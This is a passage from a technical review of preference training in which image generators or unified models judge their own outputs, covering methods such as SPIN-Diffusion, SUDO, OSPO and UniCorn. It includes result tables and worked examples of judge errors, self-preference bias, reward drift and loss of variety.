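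SOLACE may be more useful as a second stage. Training the medium model on PickScore raised that score to 23.50 but lowered GenEval to 0.54. Adding SOLACE afterwards raised GenEval to 0.77, higher than SOLACE reached alone. PickScore fell to 22.73, erasing about two thirds of the first stage's gain, though Kim and Cho call the drop mild.

They don't compare SOLACE with Diffusion-DPO. That comparison exists only for methods in which the model doesn't judge at all.

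### SPIN-Diffusion: the model's own image always loses

A developer can also avoid using a judge by deciding in advance which kind of image is preferred. OSPO does this with altered prompts. SPIN-Diffusion, from *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), uses a simpler rule. It always treats the dataset image as chosen and the model's own image for the same prompt as rejected.

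The loss has the same form as Diffusion-DPO's. After each round, the trained model becomes both the reference model and the source of rejected images, so the next round trains the model against its previous version. Yuan, Chen and colleagues prove that training can stop once the model's images have the same distribution as the dataset's. This also limits the method, because the loss does not reward images for being better than the data.

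People, not the model, select the dataset images for SPIN-Diffusion. These are the winning images from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of human votes between AI-generated pictures. Unlike Diffusion-DPO, SPIN-Diffusion doesn't need the losing images. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is so old that only the comparison between methods is still of interest. The last row shows how often each measure agreed with the human vote on a sample of 500 prompts.

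| Training | PickScore | HPS | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.20 | 0.270 | 0.82 | 5.77 |
| SFT on winning images | 21.45 | 0.275 | 1.11 | 5.95 |
| Diffusion-DPO, released model | 21.59 | 0.272 | 0.96 | 5.86 |
| Diffusion-DPO, retrained | 21.89 | 0.275 | 1.05 | 5.89 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 1 | 21.67 | 0.273 | 1.01 | 6.12 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 3 | 22.00 | 0.276 | 1.12 | 6.25 |
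| *Agreement with human votes* | *74%* | *62%* | *62%* | *52%* |

After three rounds, SPIN-Diffusion beat the retrained Diffusion-DPO model on 70% of prompts, judged by the average of the four scores. It won most often on the aesthetic score, at 87%, but that score agreed with people only slightly more often than chance. On the other three, it won between 56% and 62% of the time. Each comparison also used the best of five images, picked with the same four scores.

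Yuan, Chen and colleagues got better results by replacing the rejected images between rounds. When they kept training in the first round, with images from the original model as the rejected ones, PickScore and HPS fell. Both scores rose when they started a second round with new rejected images.

### SUDO: any other picture loses

Peng and colleagues' SUDO (self-supervised direct preference optimization) doesn't generate images during training. The rejected image is a random other picture from the training set, though they describe it as a degraded version of the chosen one. It may look just as good as the chosen image but almost certainly shows something else. For the prompt "a marine iguana on a surfboard", the rejected image might be a portrait. The training loss gives equal weight to Diffusion-DPO and to ordinary noise prediction on the chosen image.

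Degraded pictures worked badly as rejected examples. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, using random pictures instead raised ImageReward (multiplied by 100) from −15 to 71, and plain SFT raised it to 45. Swapping two squares of an 8 × 8 grid raised it only to 24, and blurring only to 4. A blurred picture still shows what the prompt asks for, so training against it may push the model away from the right content as well as from the blur. A random picture differs from the chosen one in how well it matches the prompt.

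As in SPIN-Diffusion, the chosen images are the winners of human votes in Pick-a-Pic, so the method saves the labelled losers but not the voting. Peng and colleagues compare it with the Diffusion-DPO models that Wallace and colleagues released, which learned from both images of each human-labelled pair. These are average scores on 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts:

| Model and test | No training | SFT | Diffusion-DPO | SUDO |
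|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | 20.57 | 21.10 | 20.91 | 21.23 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, CLIPScore | 32.58 | 33.75 | 33.19 | 34.79 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, ImageReward | −14.8 | 45.0 | 4.1 | 71.0 |
| SDXL, PickScore | 22.10 | 21.48 | 22.57 | 22.34 |
| SDXL, CLIPScore | 35.86 | 35.67 | 37.30 | 37.53 |
| SDXL, ImageReward | 50.6 | 30.9 | 81.1 | 104.0 |

Even SFT beats Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the older model. Stronger models generated most of the Pick-a-Pic images, so Stable Diffusion 1.5 improves just by imitating them. SUDO and SPIN-Diffusion both benefit from this.

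SDXL gives a cleaner test because the training images are no better than the ones it already generates. SFT makes SDXL worse, but SUDO still improves it, which suggests that the mismatched pictures are themselves a useful training signal. SUDO is well ahead of Diffusion-DPO on ImageReward and almost level with it on CLIPScore. Diffusion-DPO leads on PickScore, beating the original SDXL on 73% of prompts, compared with 61% for SUDO. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic votes, so it may favour Diffusion-DPO, which trains on them most directly.

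*Self-Supervised Direct Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, is by the same five researchers as SUDO and is probably its later version. They conclude that training on automatically made pairs works better than conventional DPO, and they credit the greater variety of comparisons. The size of any such lead depends on the baseline. When Yuan, Chen and colleagues retrained Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, its PickScore was 0.30 higher than the released version's, almost as large a gain as SUDO's lead of 0.32 over that same released version.

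## When the judge shares the generator's errors

SPIN-Diffusion and SUDO avoid labelling errors by deciding in advance which kind of image is better. A model that chooses the better image in each pair itself can choose wrongly, and the damage depends on the kind of error. It may make scattered mistakes, misread the same details it draws wrongly, or accept almost everything it draws. Over a long training run, the generator can also drift towards images that the judge overrates, or produce candidates so alike that the judge can no longer rank them.

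### Scattered mistakes mostly waste pairs

Suppose 40% of a model's images match their prompts, and the model accepts 90% of the right images and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 images, it accepts 36 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 75% of the accepted images are right. It refuses 4 right ones and 48 wrong ones. The table shows the pairs that result from drawing one accepted and one refused image at random, and how they change if the model accepts half of the wrong images.

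| Chosen image | Rejected image | Judge accepts 20% of wrong images | Judge accepts 50% of wrong images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 69% | 48% |
| Right | Right | 6% | 6% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 23% | 40% |
| Wrong | Right | 2% | 5% |

The lenient judge produces fewer useful pairs, but its correct pairs still outnumber the reversed ones by nine to one. If $a$ is the share of right images that the judge accepts and $b$ the share of wrong ones, the ratio of correct to reversed pairs is

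$$\frac{a\,(1-b)}{b\,(1-a)},$$

which is 36 for the stricter judge and 9 for the lenient one. The share of right images cancels out, so the ratio is the same for easy and hard prompts. It is above 1 whenever the judge accepts right images more often than wrong ones. With enough pairs, the average push on the generator then goes in the right direction.

More pairs are wasted on hard prompts, though. If only 10% of the images are right, the stricter judge still produces 36 correct pairs for each reversed one, but about two thirds of all pairs compare two wrong images.

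Repeating a judgement reduces mistakes that are independent of each other. Yuan and colleagues averaged three grades in their text experiments. If the stricter judge answered three times and the majority decided, it would accept 10% of the wrong images instead of 20%. But a model that misreads a picture once will usually misread it again.

### A shared blind spot reverses the labels

Now suppose a model confuses "left" and "right" both when it draws and when it judges. Its wrong images are mirror images of what the prompt asks for, and it accepts 90% of those but only 20% of the correct ones. With 40% of the images correct, as before, 73% of the pairs are reversed and 2% are correctly ordered. DPO then trains the generator away from the correct arrangement on every such prompt.

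Drawing 30 candidates instead of 10 only makes it more certain that the top-scoring image is mirrored, and averaging several of the judge's answers preserves the same mistake.

Complete reversal is an extreme case. More often, the judge probably can't tell right images from wrong ones and accepts both at the same rate. Reversed pairs are then as common as correct ones, and the labels depend on whatever else affects the judge's decisions. If the judge can't count but accepts sharp pictures more often, prompts about counting will train the generator to draw sharper pictures.

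### How many failures Janus-Pro and Show-o notice

For each GenEval task, *Turning Internal Gap into Self-Improvement* reports the share of images that GenEval passes and the share that the model itself rejects. GenEval fails 38.5% of Janus-Pro's counting images, while Janus-Pro rejects 2.5%. Even if GenEval also failed every image that Janus-Pro rejected, Janus-Pro would have detected only about 6% of the failures (2.5 out of 38.5).

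| GenEval task | Janus-Pro-7B: GenEval fails | Model refuses | Noticed at most | Show-o: GenEval fails | Model refuses | Noticed at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 14.1% | 4.0% | 29% | 19.2% | 2.0% | 11% |
| Counting | 38.5% | 2.5% | 6% | 23.8% | 2.5% | 11% |
| Colours | 16.0% | 2.1% | 13% | 14.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Position | 25.0% | 5.0% | 20% | 72.0% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Two objects with a colour each | 29.0% | 20.0% | 69% | 47.0% | 0% | 0% |

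Janus-Pro may detect most colours placed on the wrong object, but by this measure it accepts at least 80% of wrong positions and 94% of wrong counts. Show-o accepts at least 97% of wrong positions.

These ceilings assume that GenEval identifies failures correctly, but its detector also fails some good images. Each task has only about 80 to 100 prompts, so a few refusals make a visible difference. Even so, GenEval would have to be wrong about nearly all of Show-o's 72 position failures for Show-o to count as a careful judge.

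Show-o rejected only one of 300 texture images, or 0.33%. This low rejection rate probably explains why only 226 of about 6,000 candidate prompts yielded a usable training example. Han, Chen and colleagues note that BAGEL and BLIP3-o, although stronger models, reject more of their own images than Show-o does.

### Outside checks of the self-judge

Han, Chen and colleagues' evidence that their models judge images better than they generate them comes from refused images. Their win rate also covers accepted images, but counts only verdicts that training changed. Across six unified models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B agreed with more than half of the refusals on most tasks. People who checked the refusals agreed with them at similar rates, differing from Qwen on average by 1 percentage point on easy prompts and by 8 on prompts about textures, positions and complex scenes. The difference was 20 points on prompts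 that require scientific knowledge, such as what a sweetgum tree looks like in winter, so Qwen's own judgements are doubtful there.

Checking refused images is a poor way to distinguish a strict judge from a lenient one. In the worked example, 92% of the refused images are wrong if the judge accepts 20% of wrong images, and 88% are wrong if it accepts half of them. Checking accepted images is much more informative, because 75% of them are right in the first case and 55% in the second. By having people check 200 accepted images, a developer could estimate either share to within about seven percentage points. A few hundred human judgements per category would therefore be enough to detect a lenient judge, as well as a blind spot that an outside model shares.

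Oh and colleagues made a broader comparison for OSPO, covering both acceptances and refusals. Janus-Pro-7B and InternVL3.5-14B answered the same yes-or-no questions about the same images and agreed on 87% of them. Agreement was 85% for relations and lowest for layout, at 80%. If disagreements were independent, 87% agreement per question would have the models agreeing on all three questions about an image only 66% of the time. Even when the models agree, both may have misread an arrangement in the same way.

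They then let InternVL do the filtering and trained Janus-Pro again:

| Filter | Attributes | Layout | Complex | DPG-Bench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro itself | 75.6 | 44.7 | 41.5 | 85.61 | 83.0 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 75.6 | 44.0 | 41.1 | 85.84 | 82.4 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that self-judging introduces no meaningful confirmation bias. This is a fair conclusion for OSPO, because the altered prompts had already determined which image in each pair was preferred, and a judging error could only affect whether the pair was kept. In best-of-N pairing, which SILMM uses, the same error would determine which image the model learns to prefer, so the result doesn't rule out confirmation bias there.

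Han, Chen and colleagues' SFT experiment tests the judge more directly, because the judge alone decides which images the model trains on. Training on images chosen by Qwen instead of Janus-Pro raised the texture, shape and colour scores by almost three points each, but the position score by only 0.4, even though Janus-Pro seems to judge position poorly. Qwen may also judge position poorly, or Janus-Pro may generate too few correct arrangements for any judge to find.

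### Filtering out doubtful pairs

A developer can discard pairs that the judge is unsure about. Besides applying its 0.6 threshold to the chosen image, the revised OSPO drops a pair if the rejected image passes every question. Among the pairs that remain for a prompt, it selects the one whose chosen image scores highest. Oh and colleagues tested these two steps separately:

| Steps used | Attributes, expanded prompts | GenEval, expanded prompts | Attributes, short prompts | GenEval, short prompts |
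|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 71.6 | 81.3 | 61.8 | 81.6 |
| Filtering only | 72.5 | 81.0 | 54.9 | 81.4 |
| Selection only | 72.4 | 80.5 | 62.7 | 81.4 |
| Both | 75.6 | 83.1 | 64.1 | 82.3 |

Using both steps together improved results in every setting, including a four-point gain on attributes with expanded prompts. Either step alone helped little, and filtering alone lowered the attribute score by seven points with short prompts. The paper nevertheless describes both steps as consistently helpful. A filter that relies on the model's confidence may leave mostly easy prompts. It can remove scattered mistakes but not errors the judge makes confidently, such as those from a blind spot it shares with the generator.

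### Self-preference

Models may also rate their own output too highly. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) measured this for captions, not for generated images. Twelve models each captioned 4,500 images, and every model then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human captions for comparison and once without, for a total of about 1.3 million scores.

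A judge that gives its own captions a higher average score than another judge does is not necessarily biased. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own captions 0.80 on average and GPT-4o gave Gemini's captions 0.69, but Gemini might score all captions higher. Koyama and colleagues therefore standardise each judge's scores to remove differences in strictness. They then standardise the scores that each caption writer received from the twelve judges to remove differences in caption quality. If a model's resulting score for its own captions is above zero, it rated them higher than the other judges did on average, after adjusting for strictness.

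All twelve results were above zero, which would happen about once in 4,000 times if each were equally likely to fall on either side. The highest was 3.02, for InternVL2.5-8B. The maximum possible among twelve standardised scores is about 3.3, so InternVL's rating of its own captions was close to the most extreme outlier possible. But a high value doesn't necessarily mean the bias is large, because even a small difference makes a rating unusual when the other eleven judges agree closely.

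Studies of text differ on the size of the effect. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews them and describes self-preference as real but small, variable and mostly a matter of style. In one comparison it cites, 20 judges rated pairs of equal quality, and eight favoured their own text while nine favoured the other text. Some apparent self-preference is justified, because strong models often prefer their own answers when those are correct.

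Best-of-N pairing is unaffected if a self-judge overrates all of its own model's images equally, because every candidate comes from that model and their order stays the same. The same bias does harm a method with a fixed threshold, such as OSPO, because more failed images would score above 0.6 and stay in the training data. A bias that varies between candidates is worse, because it can change their order. Koyama and colleagues suggest that judges overrate output they assign a high probability. If that carries over to images, a self-judge would favour the most typical candidate over the one that best matches an unusual prompt.

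The caption study also found that related models favour each other. LLaVA-1.5, for example, overrated captions from other LLaVA models. An external judge related to the generator may therefore not be fully independent. Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared self-judging with an external judge on OmniGen2, but the external judge, Qwen3-VL-30B, came from the same family as OmniGen2's own understanding branch, the older Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Averaging several judges reduced the bias in the caption study, though a developer who does this no longer relies on the model alone.

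### Drifting towards images the judge overrates

Even a rare flaw can spread if the judge scores it highly. Suppose that 1% of a model's images have the flaw and the judge always gives them the top score. With ten candidates per prompt, about 10% of the chosen images will have it. If training made the model reproduce its chosen images exactly, about 63% of the images chosen in the next round would have the flaw. Real training moves the model much less per round, but in the same direction.

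SOLACE shows this drift most plainly. Under the wrong settings, its confidence score rose while the images turned blank. Huang, Zhang and colleagues may have seen a milder form when they trained BAGEL on its own ratings from 1 to 5. The model's score on short TIIF-Bench prompts fell from 75.2 to 67.5, and its scores on long prompts and GenEval also fell. Random errors would probably have left the model near its starting point, so the ratings seem to have rewarded something other than how well the images matched their prompts.

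UniCorn raises the same question less obviously. In this method, from Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), BAGEL writes 5,000 prompts, draws eight images for each, and rates each image from 0 to 10 against written criteria. They also built a second version in which Qwen3-VL-235B constructs the training data. The table compares the two versions on three image-generation tests and on the team's own test, UniCycle.

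| Test | BAGEL | UniCorn, own data | UniCorn, data from Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIIF (following instructions) | 71.4 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| WISE (world knowledge) | 50.0 | 55.0 | 54.0 |
| OneIG-EN (general) | 36.1 | 42.6 | 44.9 |
| UniCycle | 36.6 | 46.5 | 40.0 |

In UniCycle, a model draws a picture and then answers questions about it. A language model compares the answers with the prompt and with reference answers, but no other model examines the picture. The self-trained version has a clear lead only on this test. Han, Fang and colleagues interpret that lead as evidence that self-play coordinates drawing and understanding better than outside supervision does. It could also mean that the generator has learned to draw pictures that the same model interprets favourably, or that the model has learned to answer as though its pictures match their prompts. Having a different model answer the questions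 about both versions' pictures would help to separate these explanations.

The concern is realistic. In Mao and colleagues' SFT experiment, Show-o learned to answer questions about its own pictures correctly, but it could then hardly name the objects in other models' pictures.

Several designs try to limit this drift. *SRUM* (2025) has a unified model score separate regions of its image as well as the whole, so a good overall impression can't hide a bad detail. An outside tool may help locate the regions, but the model assigns the scores. *Mutually Adversarial Self-Training with Evolving Data for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) has the drawing and understanding branches produce difficult inputs for each other, while two fixed functions score the results. Fixed functions can't drift with the generator, but they keep any errors they start with. In SOLACE, a frozen judge did slightly worse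 than one that changed during training.

Another option is to combine confidence with an external reward. *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* acknowledges that confidence does not align strongly with human preference and can't target a particular goal on its own. Its evidence for less reward hacking comes from adding the confidence reward after training on an external one, so both rewards shape the model.

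### Training the judge as well

A judge can also get worse when the model is trained only to generate images. If generation and judging share weights, this training may damage the model's ability to answer questions, and the next round would start with a worse judge. UniCorn tries to prevent this by adding three kinds of example to the usual image-generation examples. The model learns to produce the original prompt from its best image, to reproduce its rating of an image along with its reasons, and to turn a poor image into a better one.

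Han, Fang and colleagues left out one or more kinds at a time. MME, MMBench and MMVP test image understanding.

| Training data | TIIF, short prompts | MME, perception | MMBench | MMVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BAGEL) | 71.0 | 1685 | 84.6 | 69.3 |
| All four kinds | 74.7 | 1660 | 84.1 | 70.0 |
| Without descriptions | 74.5 | 1653 | 84.3 | 68.0 |
| Without ratings | 74.2 | 1542 | 82.6 | 65.3 |
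| Without corrections | 73.8 | 1632 | 84.2 | 71.3 |
| Drawing only | 72.3 | 311 | 24.3 | 7.1 |

Training BAGEL only on image generation made its understanding scores collapse, while its generation improved slightly. The scores fell so steeply on every test that the model may have stopped producing usable answers. A developer who looked only at image-generation benchmarks would have missed this, and a second round with this model as judge would have been pointless. Janus-Pro kept its understanding after training on image generation alone in both Han, Chen and colleagues' work and SUDER, so the collapse isn't inevitable.

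Of the three additions, the ratings did the most to maintain the model's understanding. But the model produced these ratings itself, so training on them can preserve its judgement without correcting it. Understanding stayed roughly level, and Han, Fang and colleagues list the lack of a significant gain as a limitation.

Training on the descriptions can reinforce the judge's errors as well as the generator's. If a prompt asks for seven frogs and the judge wrongly gives its top rating to a picture with six, the model learns to describe that picture as "seven frogs". UniCorn ran for only one round, which is too short to show whether such errors accumulate.

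### Loss of variety

Preference training can also make a model's images more alike. Suppose a prompt allows two equally correct styles, the model draws each half of the time, and the judge prefers the first in 55% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2. DPO's optimum multiplies the odds of the first style by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that is a factor of 7.4, so the model would draw the first style 88% of the time. With SILMM's $\beta$ of 0.2, it would be 73%. Training normally stops well before this optimum, but a slight preference unrelated to the prompt can still become a strong bias in the model's images.

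Researchers have observed this loss of variety with external rewards. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) describes image generators that draw nearly identical characters from similar viewpoints after online reinforcement learning. It attributes this to rewarding each image on its own, which favours whichever type of image scores highest. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, adds that reward models tend to give higher scores to certain styles, compositions and colours.

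DPO has a similar effect on diffusion models. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tracks how much images for the same prompt differ in appearance and in the features a vision model extracts from them. Standard DPO retained less variety than the paper's own method on both measures, and the gap widened as training went on.

Except for SOLACE, these results don't come from self-judges. Kim and Cho found no loss of variety in SOLACE with their recommended settings. The usual benchmarks, GenEval and T2I-CompBench++, would not detect such a loss because they score each image separately, so a model that always drew the same green bench in the same light would lose no points.

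One remedy is to reward unusual images. It groups the images for a prompt by similarity and adds $\lambda/|C_i|$ to each image's reward, where $|C_i|$ is the size of the image's group and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the bonus. If 16 images form one group of 12 and another of four, then with $\lambda = 0.6$ each image in the large group gains 0.05 and each in the small one gains 0.15. The bonus would also favour images that are unusual because they are wrong, so the method still needs a judge that can recognise the wrong ones.

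### Pairs that grow too similar

Less variety also weakens preference pairs. As the generator improves, its worst candidates get better along with its best ones, so the judge compares candidates that differ less in quality. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, measured this for text by repeating the self-rewarding procedure with Llama 3.1 8B and having GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected answers. Over the rounds, the gap between the two scores shrank to a ninth of its original size.

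They explain why learning then slows. The DPO gradient contains the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. Under some smoothness assumptions, that difference satisfies

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big\| \;\le\; C\,\|h_w - h_l\|,$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and the rejected answer, and $C$ is a finite number that depends on the pair. As the representations converge, the bound goes to zero and leaves DPO with almost nothing to learn from.

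Narrower gaps also lead to more wrong labels. If the judge's error in comparing two answers is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of half the original gap, the judge reverses about 2% of pairs at the original gap and 41% once the gap has shrunk to a ninth of its size.

Wang and colleagues widen the gap by using earlier and later versions of the model. For each prompt, the current model and the initial model each generate seven answers, and the current model scores them all. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring answer from either model becomes the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which generates seven more answers. The best of these replaces the chosen answer if it scores higher. The current model then trains on the improved pairs.

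Two rounds of this raised Llama 3.1 8B to a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding with a similar amount of computation. Qwen2.5-7B reached 34.4 on Arena-Hard, another test of open-ended answers, compared with 21.5. Training only on the top-rated answers did much worse. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the AlpacaEval win rate with that method rose from 6.0% to 7.3% in the second round but had fallen to 5.6% after the fourth.

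A shrinking gap between chosen and rejected images could explain why SILMM, HermesFlow and OSPO gained so little after their first round, but the evidence for reusing old rejected images is mixed. SPIN-Diffusion did better with fresh rejected images than with old ones. Wang and colleagues' method differs because it replaces the chosen answers in every round and uses an old answer only when it scores lowest. Testing this method on images would require generating few extra images, since a best-of-N method already has the initial model's candidates and could keep reusing its first-round prompts.
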